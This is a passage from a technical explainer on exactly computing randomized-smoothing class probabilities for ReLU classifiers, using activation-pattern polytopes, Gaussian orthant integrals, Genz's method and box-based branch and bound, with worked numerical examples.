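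GELU(t) = tΦ(t) and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)) resemble ReLU with its kink smoothed out. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, BERT and GPT-2 used GELU, and many current models use SwiGLU, which multiplies the SiLU of one linear map of the input by a second linear map of the input. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. Replacing SiLU with ReLU would not make such a layer piecewise affine, because the product of two affine functions is quadratic. Llama models also divide each activation vector by its own length before every block (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026), which is not a piecewise-affine operation either.

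Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. It multiplies "queries" by "keys", applies softmax to get weights, and uses these to average the "values". Queries, keys and values are affine functions of the layer's input. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that even with ReLU in place of softmax, attention is piecewise cubic, because it multiplies three affine functions together. The boundaries between its pieces are also curved, since they lie where a product of a query and a key changes sign. Each further layer can triple the degree, so twelve layers allow polynomials of degree up to 3^12 = 531,441.

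Most current transformers are therefore not piecewise affine, and neither are many image classifiers. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, test six architectures on ImageNet, of which only ResNet101 is piecewise affine. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, while EVA-02 and EfficientNet, a convolutional network, use SiLU. MobileNetV4 combines ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

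A transformer can be designed to be piecewise affine. *Multiplication-Free Transformer Training via Piecewise Affine Operations* (2023) reports little or no loss in quality from replacing matrix multiplications, softmax and layer normalisation with piecewise-affine versions. Doing the same for the rest of training, including the optimiser, lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 0.9 points. One could also approximate an existing GELU network in this way, but an exact sum would then give the class probabilities of the approximation rather than those of the original network.

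The softmax at the end of most classifiers is not piecewise affine either, but for hard smoothing we can remove it. It preserves the order of the raw scores, so f returns the same class for every input without it. For soft smoothing we cannot remove it, and the averages are not volumes of polytopes, so the sum derived next applies only to hard smoothing.

### Splitting the integral

Take a network with N hidden ReLU units and K classes, and let ζ be an activation pattern. In the region of ζ, the score of class c at a point u is v_c·u + a_c for some vector v_c and number a_c. Class c therefore beats class s where

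(v_c − v_s)·u + (a_c − a_s) > 0,

which is another linear inequality. To win, class c must beat the K − 1 other classes. The points of the region where f returns c thus satisfy N inequalities for the pattern and K − 1 for the class. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write this set out explicitly and note that it is again a polytope. Call it Q(ζ, c).

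Every noisy input has exactly one activation pattern, so we can add up the probabilities pattern by pattern:

p_c(x) = sum over all patterns ζ of P(x + ε ∈ Q(ζ, c)).

Each term is the Gaussian measure of a polytope, meaning the probability that the noisy input lands in it. The sum has at most 2^N terms, though most patterns usually don't occur.

Ties between classes rarely affect the sum, because two scores are normally equal only on a flat boundary, which has no volume and so has probability zero. If two classes have identical scores throughout a region, f must break the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the class listed first, and the sum must use the same rule.

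The polytopes depend only on the network's weights, so changing the input x or the noise level σ changes only their Gaussian measures.

### Finding the inequalities

The weights directly determine the inequalities for a given pattern, and Chaudhari and Moura (2025) give a recursion for them in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*. The paper covers networks whose inputs follow any mixture of Gaussians. Smoothing is the case of a single Gaussian with mean x and covariance σ²I.

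Let the network have L layers, with weight matrices W_ℓ and constant vectors b_ℓ. Let h_ℓ be the vector of values that layer ℓ computes before applying ReLU:

h_1 = W_1 u + b_1, and h_ℓ = W_ℓ relu(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ.

The last vector, h_L, holds the class scores. For each hidden layer, let z_ℓ be the part of the pattern for that layer, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Let diag(z_ℓ) be the square matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inside the region, applying ReLU to h_ℓ is the same as multiplying it by diag(z_ℓ). Starting from C_1 = W_1 and d_1 = b_1, repeated substitution gives

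C_ℓ = W_ℓ diag(z_{ℓ−1}) C_{ℓ−1},

d_ℓ = W_ℓ diag(z_{ℓ−1}) d_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ,

so that h_ℓ = C_ℓ u + d_ℓ for every u in the region. The region consists of the points where the entries of C_ℓ u + d_ℓ are positive for units that are on and zero or negative for units that are off, in every hidden layer. (Lemma 1 of Chaudhari and Moura has a minus sign in front of the constants, but the plus sign is correct, and their Proposition 1 uses it.) For leaky ReLU, the zeros in diag(z_ℓ) become the small slope that the unit applies to negative values.

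The recursion accepts any list of zeros and ones, including lists that no input produces. For those lists, the inequalities contradict each other and the polytope is empty.

A small network from Stargalla and colleagues illustrates the recursion. It has two inputs, u_1 and u_2, two hidden layers of three units each, and no constants. The first layer applies ReLU to u_1, u_2 and −u_2, giving r_1, r_2 and r_3. The second applies ReLU to −r_1 + r_2 − r_3, to r_2 and to r_3. The output is the first result minus the second plus the third.

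In one pattern, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. For the first layer, this requires u_1 > 0, u_2 > 0 and −u_2 ≤ 0, and the layer outputs u_1, u_2 and 0. For the second layer, it requires u_2 − u_1 > 0, u_2 > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. These six conditions reduce to u_2 > u_1 > 0, a 45-degree wedge where the classifier's output is (u_2 − u_1) − u_2 = −u_1.

A Gaussian centred at the origin is the same in every direction, so the wedge has probability 45/360, or 1/8. Of the 64 possible lists of six zeros and ones, only seven occur as patterns. Two of these occur only on half-lines, which have probability zero. The regions for the other five have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

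### Each term as an orthant probability

In most networks the polytopes have slanted sides and the centre of the noise is not a point of symmetry, so the integrals are not so easy. Chaudhari and Moura simplify the shape of the region by changing coordinates. They stack the matrices C_1, …, C_{L−1} on top of each other to form one matrix C with N rows, and they stack the vectors d_1, …, d_{L−1} in the same way to form d. Then they look at the vector

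Y = C(x + ε) + d.

Y is an affine function of Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian with mean Cx + d and covariance matrix σ²CCᵀ. The noisy input lies in the region of ζ exactly when each coordinate of Y has the sign that ζ prescribes. The points with a prescribed sign in every coordinate form an orthant, which in two dimensions is a quadrant. Each pattern's probability is therefore an orthant probability, which statisticians have studied at length. The sides of the region now follow the coordinate axes, and the angles between the original sides determine the correlations between the coordinates of Y.

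The signs of Y are enough to determine whether an input lies in the region, even though Y generally differs from the values the network computes outside it. The first layer's part of Y is always correct. If its signs match the pattern, the second layer's part is also correct, and so on through the network. If some signs do not match, the first layer with a mismatch still has the correct values, so the input has a different pattern.

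Computing the probability of class c requires K − 1 extra rows in C and d, one for each other class s. The new row of C is row c of C_L minus row s, and the new entry of d is entry c of d_L minus entry s. The corresponding coordinates of Y are the differences between the score of class c and the scores of the other classes, so all of them must be positive for the classifier to choose c. The probability that all N + K − 1 coordinates have the right sign is the measure of Q(ζ, c), and adding these probabilities over all patterns gives p_c. Chaudhari and Moura append the output layer itself because they want the distribution of the output values. A two-class network with a single score needs only one extra row, which is C_L.

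### More conditions than dimensions

Chaudhari and Moura's formula integrates a Gaussian density over the orthant, which requires an invertible covariance matrix. The matrix is not invertible when the hidden units outnumber the input dimensions, because C then has more rows than columns and some coordinates of Y are fixed combinations of the others. Y therefore lies in a flat subset of its space and has no ordinary density on the full space.

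The covariance matrix is non-invertible more often than their remark suggests. The recursion builds every row of C_2, C_3 and so on by combining rows of W_1, so the stacked matrix has the same rank (number of independent rows) as W_1, which is at most the number of units in the first layer. With two or more hidden layers, the covariance matrix is therefore never invertible, however many inputs the network has. With one hidden layer, it is not invertible once we append the score differences. Computing a class probability of a ReLU network therefore always involves a non-invertible covariance matrix.

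The probability itself is still well defined, and only the density formula fails. Chaudhari and Moura suggest a change of variables, for instance with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix that have nonzero eigenvalues. If C has rank r, we can write

Y = Cx + d + σAt,

where t consists of r independent standard Gaussian numbers and A is a matrix with r columns and AAᵀ = CCᵀ. Each sign condition on Y is now a linear inequality in t, so the integral is once again over a polytope, this time in r dimensions. Since r cannot exceed the number of inputs or the number of first-layer units, this helps if the first layer is narrow. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates and a first layer of 16 units, each integral has at most 16 dimensions. If the first layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, r is usually equal to d and the integral is as hard as the original one.

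The non-invertible case also requires care with strict and non-strict inequalities. In the wedge example, the third unit of the second layer is constant at 0, so its condition, 0 ≤ 0, always holds. A program that tested for "less than zero" would give the wedge probability 0 instead of 1/8.

### A complete example

Let a network with two inputs compute

s(x) = relu(x_1) + relu(x_2) − 1,

and let f return "positive" if s(x) > 0 and "negative" otherwise. Here W_1 is the identity matrix, b_1 is zero, W_2 is the row (1, 1) and b_2 is −1. Smooth f at x = (0, 0) with σ = 1. The two hidden units give four patterns, one for each quadrant of the plane:

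| Pattern | Score in the quadrant | Where the class is positive | Gaussian measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | −1 | Nowhere | 0 |
| Only the first on | u_1 − 1 | u_1 > 1, u_2 ≤ 0 | 0.0793 |
| Only the second on | u_2 − 1 | u_2 > 1, u_1 ≤ 0 | 0.0793 |
| Both on | u_1 + u_2 − 1 | u_1 > 0, u_2 > 0, u_1 + u_2 > 1 | 0.1823 |

When only one unit is on, the conditions apply to separate coordinates, so their probabilities multiply. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1 with probability 0.1587, and the other coordinate meets its condition with probability 1/2, so each of the two quadrants with one unit on contributes 0.0793. Together they contribute 0.1587.

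With both units on, Y has the three coordinates ε_1, ε_2 and ε_1 + ε_2 − 1. The third is the sum of the first two minus 1, so the covariance matrix is not invertible, and it is easier to work in the plane. The positive part is the whole quadrant, which has measure 1/4, minus the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Four copies of this triangle make up the square |u_1| + |u_2| ≤ 1, which stands on one corner. Each side of the square is at distance 1/√2 from the centre. Rotating the square by 45 degrees leaves the Gaussian unchanged and lines the sides up with the axes, so the square has measure (2Φ(1/√2) − 1)² = 0.2709. The positive part of the quadrant therefore has measure

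1/4 − (2Φ(1/√2) − 1)²/4 = 0.1823.

Adding the terms gives p(positive) = 0.1587 + 0.1823 = 0.3409 (after rounding) and p(negative) = 0.6591. The smoothed classifier returns "negative" at the origin, with a certified radius of Φ⁻¹(0.6591) ≈ 0.41.

The nearest point on the boundary of f is (0.5, 0.5), which is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 away. As the centre of the noise moves straight towards that point, the smoothed classifier g changes its answer after a distance of about 0.45, where p(positive) reaches one half. At (0.5, 0.5), p(positive) is 0.595. The certificate is therefore much closer to g's true robustness than the distance to f's boundary suggests.

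The example also shows why the correlations in Y matter. Chaudhari and Moura report that replacing the covariance matrix with its diagonal works reasonably well in practice when the matrix is not invertible. This treats the conditions as independent, so each term becomes a product of values of Φ. With both units on, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.06, about a third of the correct 0.18. Over all the patterns, this shortcut gives p(negative) = 0.861 and a radius of 1.08. That radius would be a false certificate, because g already returns "positive" at a distance of 0.71.

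The triangle was easy only because the noise was centred at the origin. If the centre is (0.4, 0.1), the outer quadrants are still products of values of Φ and contribute 0.190. The triangle, however, is no longer a quarter of a symmetric square. Its measure is a bivariate normal integral, meaning an integral of the two-dimensional Gaussian density, which reduces here to

∫ φ(t − 0.4) [Φ(0.9 − t) − Φ(−0.1)] dt for t from 0 to 1,

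where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Numerical integration gives 0.073. The whole quadrant has measure 0.354, so p(positive) = 0.190 + 0.354 − 0.073, or about 0.47. Integrals of this kind generally have no closed formula, so even with two inputs, "exact" evaluation means that a program can compute p_c to any accuracy we ask for.

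## Why does the exact sum become unaffordable as networks grow?

To evaluate the sum, a program has to find the activation patterns that occur and integrate a Gaussian over a polytope for each one. Either step alone can make the computation infeasible.

### How many terms are there?

In a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units, each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. The linear regions are the pieces into which these n hyperplanes cut the input space. If the hyperplanes are in general position (no two are parallel, no point lies on more than d of them, and so on), the number of pieces in d dimensions is

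R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The n − 1 earlier ones cut the new hyperplane, which is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), and the sum above satisfies this rule. Three lines in the plane, for example, make 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

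With 100 units, the count rises very quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs (d) | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | about 79 million |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 |
| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

If there are at least as many inputs as units, every list of zeros and ones occurs. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, even a single layer of 100 units gives 2^100 terms. A computer evaluating a billion terms per second would need about 40 trillion years. Lowering σ makes many of the terms negligible but doesn't remove any, because the Gaussian density is positive everywhere.

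Further layers cut the regions again. Inside one region the first layer is affine, so each second-layer unit also switches at a hyperplane, and n such units cut the region into at most R(n, d) pieces. A network with L layers of n units therefore has at most R(n, d)^L regions. For two inputs and three layers of 100 units, this bound is 5,051³, or about 1.3 × 10^11.

A network with one input shows how depth can multiply regions. The function 2ReLU(u) − 4ReLU(u − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as u goes from 0 to 1. Applying it to its own output gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number of peaks. Ten such layers, with 20 units in all, produce 1,024 segments between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units produces at most 21 on the whole line.

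Real networks usually stay far below these maxima. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that the average number of patterns in randomly initialised networks is at most about the number of units raised to the power d, whatever the depth. They found similar numbers during training in experiments. With two inputs and 300 units, this means roughly 90,000 regions rather than 10^11. But the bound grows exponentially with d. With 3,072 inputs, it is far larger than 2^300, the number of lists that 300 units allow, so it gives no information.

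Counting the terms for a particular network is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six of their definitions of a linear region. Their proof starts from counting the pieces into which a set of hyperplanes divides space, which Nathan Linial had shown to be #P-complete. They build one ReLU unit per hyperplane, all switched on at one chosen point, and add up the outputs. The network then computes a different affine function on each piece, so all six definitions give the same count. With three or more hidden layers and d inputs, it is NP-hard even to guarantee an estimate above a fraction 1/(2^d + 1) of the true count. This result covers the definitions that depend only on the network's function, and does not extend to activation patterns.

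A program can always list the activation patterns by testing all 2^N lists of zeros and ones, using linear programming to check whether each list's inequalities have a solution. This uses little memory but takes exponential time. Several programs that Stargalla and colleagues cite instead start from one region and cross its sides into neighbouring ones, which avoids the lists that no input produces. For smoothing, the natural starting region is the one that contains x.

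### What does one term cost?

In one dimension a polytope is an interval, and its Gaussian measure is a difference of two values of Φ. In two dimensions, the probability of a quadrant has a simple formula if the Gaussian has mean zero. Rescaling the coordinates to make the noise circular turns the quadrant into a wedge, whose probability is its angle divided by 360 degrees. Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien (2011), in *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation*, mention exact geometric solutions of this kind for up to five dimensions. Atiya, Fayed and Abdel-Gawad (2018), in *A New Monte Carlo Based Algorithm for the Gaussian Process Classification Problem*, put the limit at three and add that no closed form exists when the mean is not zero. The zero-mean formulas almost never apply to a class probability, because the mean of Y is Cx + d, which is zero only if x lies exactly on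 every boundary.

Of the general methods Atiya and colleagues review, series expansions become unusable above about ten dimensions because they contain too many combinations of covariance matrix entries, while efficient numerical integration works up to about 20.

The standard tool is a method that Alan Genz published in 1992 and later improved. Suppose that we want the probability that all n coordinates of Y are positive. (If a unit must be off, flip the sign of its coordinate.) The method then works as follows:

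1. Write Y = m + Lt, where m is the mean, t consists of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and L is a triangular matrix. The first condition then involves only t_1, the second only t_1 and t_2, and so on.
2. Compute e_1, the probability that t_1 meets its condition. This is a single value of Φ.
3. Pick a number w_1 between 0 and 1 and set t_1 = Φ⁻¹(1 − e_1 + w_1e_1), which always meets the condition. With t_1 fixed, the probability e_2 that t_2 meets its own condition is again a value of Φ. Continue in this way up to e_n.
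4. Multiply e_1, e_2, …, e_n, and average the product over many choices of the numbers w.

The order of the coordinates affects the accuracy, so the method also chooses a good order before it starts.

The two-input network from the previous section illustrates these steps. With the noise centred at (0.4, 0.1) and both units on, class "positive" requires t_1 > −0.4, t_2 > −0.1 and t_1 + t_2 > 0.5. The first condition gives e_1 = Φ(0.4) = 0.655. Once t_1 is fixed, t_2 must exceed the larger of −0.1 and 0.5 − t_1. Averaging e_2 over five values of w_1 (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) gives 0.428. Multiplying this by e_1 gives 0.280, which is correct to three decimals.

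In many dimensions, a grid of evenly spaced values is impractical for the same reason that it fails on the original integral. Genz's method instead averages over random points, quasi-random points (fixed sequences that fill a cube more evenly than random ones), or a lattice. Cunningham and colleagues used 500,000 lattice points per integral. Each point contributes a product of probabilities rather than a hit or a miss, so the average converges much faster than with plain sampling. However, the software reports only an estimated error, not a proven bound, so the "exact" sum is often exact only up to the error in these averages. These errors add up over the terms. If 4,096 terms were each too high by 10^−5, p_A would be too high by 0.04.

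In 1992 Genz considered the method reliable for up to about ten variables. Later versions handle many more, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the estimated errors rose significantly beyond 100 dimensions. The software also returned zero for probabilities below roughly 10^−65, and single terms can be much smaller than that. Atiya and colleagues give 10^−200 as a typical orthant probability in 500 dimensions, which is so small that no feasible number of ordinary draws would land in such an orthant.

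Atiya and colleagues' own algorithm handles these cases by sampling one coordinate at a time. It draws M values of the first coordinate, discards those with the wrong sign, and replaces them with copies of the values it kept. It then does the same for the second coordinate given the first, and so on to the last. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step, so fractions of 6/10, 8/10 and 7/10 would give 0.336. They report using the algorithm on problems with up to 2,000 dimensions. But it is itself a sampling method, so using it for every term would defeat the purpose of computing the sum exactly, which is to avoid sampling.

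### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation approximates the integral without using random points. A condition such as t_1 > −0.4 can be written as a function that equals 1 on the allowed side and 0 on the other. The method replaces each of these functions with a bell-shaped Gaussian curve in the same direction. A product of Gaussians is a Gaussian times a constant, so the integral of the product has a formula.

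The program fits the curves one condition at a time. It replaces that condition's current curve in the product with the true condition, then computes the total mass, mean and variance of the result, which requires only one-dimensional formulas. It then chooses the new curve that reproduces those three numbers. The curves usually stop changing within ten rounds, and the total mass of the product is the estimate.

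Cunningham and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems for each of eight dimensions between 2 and 100, with Genz's method as the reference. When the region was a box aligned with the axes, the median relative error in the logarithm of the probability was below 10^−4, and errors above 1% were rare. The program was typically ten to a thousand times faster than Genz's method. On general polytopes the errors were typically ten to a hundred times larger, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the answer can be "almost arbitrarily wrong".

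The favourable case has exactly as many conditions as dimensions. A class probability never fits it, even though the sides of its orthant follow the axes, because its covariance matrix is never invertible. The change of variables that removes the surplus dimensions turns the orthant into a polytope with more conditions than dimensions. Some of these conditions are often redundant, like the six that reduced to two in the 45-degree wedge, and Cunningham and colleagues expected larger errors when conditions are redundant or nearly parallel. Because the method has no error bound and extra computing time doesn't improve its answer, it is a poor basis for a certificate, however accurate it is on average.

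### Networks small enough to evaluate

Exact evaluation is realistic if the network has only a few inputs. For a fixed input dimension d and number of layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the width, and each term is an integral over d dimensions. With two or three inputs, ordinary numerical integration can compute each term to high accuracy.

A small number of hidden units also limits the sum, however many inputs there are. With 20 units, there are at most about a million patterns, and no integral has more than 20 dimensions. Stargalla and colleagues describe counting activation patterns as fixed-parameter tractable in the number of units, meaning that the running time grows faster than polynomially only in that number. With 48 units, the limit on the number of patterns is already 2.8 × 10^14.

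The remaining case is a first layer of low rank. If W_1 has rank r, the change of variables reduces each integral to r dimensions. The number of regions also falls, because the network uses the input u only through W_1u and so behaves like a network with r inputs. For example, if a CIFAR-10 classifier has 100 units in its first layer and W_1 has rank 2, that layer makes at most 5,051 regions instead of 2^100, and every term is a two-dimensional integral. At rank 1, the regions are intervals, and each term is a difference of two values of Φ. A trained first layer is unlikely to have such a low rank unless its designer imposed it. Reducing the rank after training changes f, so the sum would describe a different classifier.

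Chaudhari and Moura suggest a related shortcut, which is to approximate the covariance matrix of Y by a diagonal matrix plus one of low rank. A formula that Atiya and colleagues use as a test case shows how this helps. If coordinates i and j have covariance d_id_j and each coordinate has variance 1 and mean 0, we can write every coordinate as d_iu plus independent noise, with one shared Gaussian number u. Given u, the coordinates are independent, so the orthant probability is

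∫ φ(u) ∏ Φ(d_iu/√(1 − d_i²)) du,

which is a one-dimensional integral even for 500 coordinates. The covariance matrices of real networks do not generally have this form, so for them the shortcut gives an approximation with no stated error.

### Chaudhari and Moura's experiments

Chaudhari and Moura tested their formulas on a network with three hidden layers of 4 units each, using the "moons" data, points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. With 12 hidden units there are at most 4,096 patterns, so they could go through all of them. For two test points with Gaussian noise, as in smoothing, they computed the probability of every pattern and the distribution of the network's output. They report excellent agreement with one million random draws, but show it only in plots.

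They also computed error rates over the whole data set. The formulas need Gaussian inputs, so they first fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to each class. The computed false positive and false negative rates were 14.49% and 8.76%, while simulation gave 13.10% and 9.78%. With a million draws, the random error on such rates is only about 0.03 percentage points, too small to explain gaps of 1.4 and 1.0 points. The gaps include the error from fitting the mixture to the data. Smoothing avoids this source of error because its noise is Gaussian by design.

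The network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, had three layers of 16 units. Each unit can be on or off, which gives 2^48 patterns. Going through them all is impractical, so an algorithm looks for the likely ones. It first computes the probability that each first-layer unit is on, which is a value of Φ. If the probability is far enough from one half, the algorithm fixes the unit as on or off, and otherwise it tries both. It then repeats this in the next layer for every pattern it has kept, with at most 10 undecided units per layer.

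The algorithm fixes every unit whose probability of being on differs from 0.5 by more than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it fixes units with probabilities above 0.6 or below 0.4. At 0.4, it fixes only those above 0.9 or below 0.1. Chaudhari and Moura modelled each digit's images as one Gaussian and measured the share of test images whose pattern was on the resulting list. At the lowest threshold, this share ranged from 0.01 to 0.16 across digits. At the highest, it ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, and was 1.00 for four of the ten digits.

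Coverage of 0.63 is much too low for certification, where p_A often has to be above 0.99. A loss of about this size can arise when the algorithm fixes ten independent units that each have a 5% chance of being in the other state, because the list then misses 40% of the inputs. But the MNIST inputs varied over all images of a digit, and noise around a single image may leave more units almost certain. Chaudhari and Moura also tested noise around single images, using 32 units per layer. They used their list of patterns to compute the singular values of the network's matrix of derivatives, and the histograms closely matched those from 2,000 random draws.

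### Leaving terms out

A list that misses some patterns can still give a valid certificate. Every term in the sum for p_A is a probability, so none is negative. Take any set S of patterns, and for each pattern ζ in S let b_ζ be a proven lower bound on the measure of Q(ζ, A). Then

sum of b_ζ over S ≤ sum of the true measures over S ≤ p_A.

The total on the left is safe to use in the formula for the radius however one chooses the patterns, even with a crude search such as Chaudhari and Moura's. Lower bounds for the other classes also give an upper bound on p_A, because the class probabilities sum to 1.

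In the two-input network with noise centred at the origin, the only difficult term for class "negative" was the one with both units on. The other three patterns contribute 0.250, 0.171 and 0.171, each a product of values of Φ. Their total of 0.591 certifies a radius of 0.23, while the full sum gave p(negative) = 0.659 and a radius of 0.41. Leaving out the difficult term therefore reduces the radius by almost half, but the certificate remains correct.

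Each term needs a proven bound, because an estimate from Genz's method or expectation propagation may be slightly too high, which could make the total too high as well. If a randomized method instead gives a bound with a confidence level, the certificate holds only with some probability, as with ordinary sampling.

The greater difficulty is that a large network divides the Gaussian's probability among an enormous number of activation patterns. If just 40 units were each on or off independently with equal probability, each pattern would have probability 2^−40. A program would have to sum over more than 5 × 10^11 patterns to reach a total of one half, and it can't certify a prediction with a total below that.

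### Boxes instead of linear regions

Boetius and colleagues avoid difficult integrals by dividing the input space into axis-aligned boxes. The smoothing noise is independent across coordinates, so the measure of a box is a product of differences of Φ. However, the network is usually not affine on a box, which makes it hard to determine whether the whole box belongs to one class.

The program does this with bound propagation. It starts from the smallest and largest values of each input and computes limits on each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the difference between the class scores. The limits may be loose, but they always contain the true values. Class A therefore wins everywhere in the box if the lower limit on the difference is positive, and nowhere in it if the upper limit is negative.

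The full procedure, called branch and bound, starts with one box that covers the whole space and the bounds 0 ≤ p_A ≤ 1. At each step, the program applies bound propagation to the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities. If this proves that a box lies entirely in class A, the program adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If it proves that no part of the box does, the program subtracts that probability from the upper bound. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and keeps both halves as undecided boxes. It cuts an unbounded side first at zero, then at points whose distance from zero doubles each time.

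The lower bound is a partial sum like the earlier one, with boxes in place of linear regions. The decided boxes don't overlap and lie inside the region of class A, so their total probability can't exceed p_A. The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes. Boetius and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero if the boxes are chosen and cut suitably and the decision boundary has probability zero.

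For the two-input network, with score s = relu(u_1) + relu(u_2) − 1 and noise centred at the origin, cuts at 0, 0.5 and 1 are already enough for a useful certificate:

| Boxes | Limits on s | Class | Gaussian measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates at most 0.5 | −1 to 0 | Negative | 0.478 |
| One between 0.5 and 1, the other below 0 | −0.5 to 0 | Negative | 0.150 |
| At least one above 1 | Above 0 | Positive | 0.292 |
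| Both between 0.5 and 1 | 0 to 1 | Positive | 0.022 |
| One between 0.5 and 1, the other between 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | Undecided | 0.057 |

So p(negative) lies between 0.628 and 0.685, which certifies a radius of 0.33. Splitting the undecided boxes further would bring the bounds arbitrarily close to 0.659.

Boetius and colleagues ran their program on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The smallest problems, with two or three inputs and one or two hidden units, came from FairSquare, an earlier program for checking whether a network treats two groups alike. On the problems that both programs solved, the new program took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44. The new program also solved four problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes.

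The ACAS Xu networks are much larger, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each. For inputs uniformly distributed over a box, Boetius and colleagues bounded the share that violate a safety requirement. The table compares their bounds with the exact shares, which another program, ProVe_SLR, had computed on a more powerful machine.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
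|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact share | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact share | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

These networks have 300 hidden units, so testing all 2^300 lists of zeros and ones is infeasible. If the one-hour bounds for the first network were bounds on 1 − p_A in a smoothing problem, they would certify a radius of 2.11σ, slightly less than the 2.19σ given by the exact value. The guaranteed bounds also compare fairly well with those of ε-ProVe, a program whose upper bounds are correct with 99.9% confidence. On the first network, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to reach an upper bound of 3.61%, which is looser than the guaranteed bound of 2.92% reached after 10 seconds. The guaranteed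 bound was both tighter and faster to compute in 13 of the 36 cases.

The program solved the ACAS Xu robustness problems much faster, but these problems are easier than they may sound because only two of the five inputs vary.

To find the limits of their program, Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data in which networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. With one layer of ten units, the program solved the problems with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each but did not finish the one with eight inputs within an hour. Network size mattered far less. With four inputs, the running time hardly changed as networks grew to 10,000 units in one layer or to ten layers of ten units. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

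The best programs for yes-or-no verification split the space according to whether a unit is on or off, which makes the network affine on the pieces much sooner. Boetius and colleagues did not do this because the pieces then have slanted sides and take a lot of computation to integrate over. The two kinds of sum involve the same trade-off, since linear regions make the classes easy to determine but the integrals hard, and boxes do the reverse. Their program also ignores rounding errors. To give a strict certificate, it would have to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

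Boxes become infeasible in high dimensions because small ones are needed all along the decision boundary. In the plane, halving the width of the undecided strip takes about twice as many boxes along the boundary. In d dimensions it takes about 2^(d−1) times as many, which is 16 times for ACAS Xu's five inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, cutting every coordinate once would produce as many boxes as the two-node grid has points.

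## Which classifiers allow exact and fast evaluation?

For some classifiers, a program can compute p_A exactly even with hundreds or thousands of inputs, because a property of the classifier or the noise lets it replace the d-dimensional integral with integrals of much lower dimension.

### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier returns class A for an input u when w·u + b > 0. Noise affects the answer only through w·ε, which is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The integral is therefore one-dimensional for any d. If x is on the side of class A at distance m from the boundary, the integral gives the earlier formula p_A = Φ(m/σ).

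Whenever m is positive, Φ(m/σ) exceeds one half, so g returns the same class as f at every input. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/σ)) = m, the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove both results in an appendix. For example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. This gives p_A = 0.945 at σ = 1 and p_A = 0.788 at σ = 2, but the radius is 1.6 both times. Smoothing such a classifier therefore has no benefit, but the classifier is a good test case for smoothing software.

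With K classes, the K − 1 differences between A's score and the others are jointly Gaussian, so p_A is an orthant probability in K − 1 dimensions. Numerical integration can handle the two dimensions needed for three classes and the nine needed for CIFAR-10. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 999 dimensions, but a lower bound on p_A is quick to compute. If m_s is the distance from x to the boundary between A and class s, the noise carries x across that boundary with probability Φ(−m_s/σ), and p_A is at least 1 minus the sum of these probabilities. If all 999 boundaries are at least 5σ away, p_A is at least 0.9997, which certifies a radius of 3.44σ.

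With three or more classes, g can differ from f. Suppose classes A, B and C have scores 0, −u_1 − 1 and u_1 − 1, so that f returns A when u_1 is between −1 and 1. At σ = 3, a Gaussian centred at 0 has 26% of its mass in that strip and 37% on each side, and g never returns A. At σ = 0.5, g returns A at 0, but the certified radius there is 0.92, while the distance to the boundary of g is almost exactly 1.

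### Decision trees

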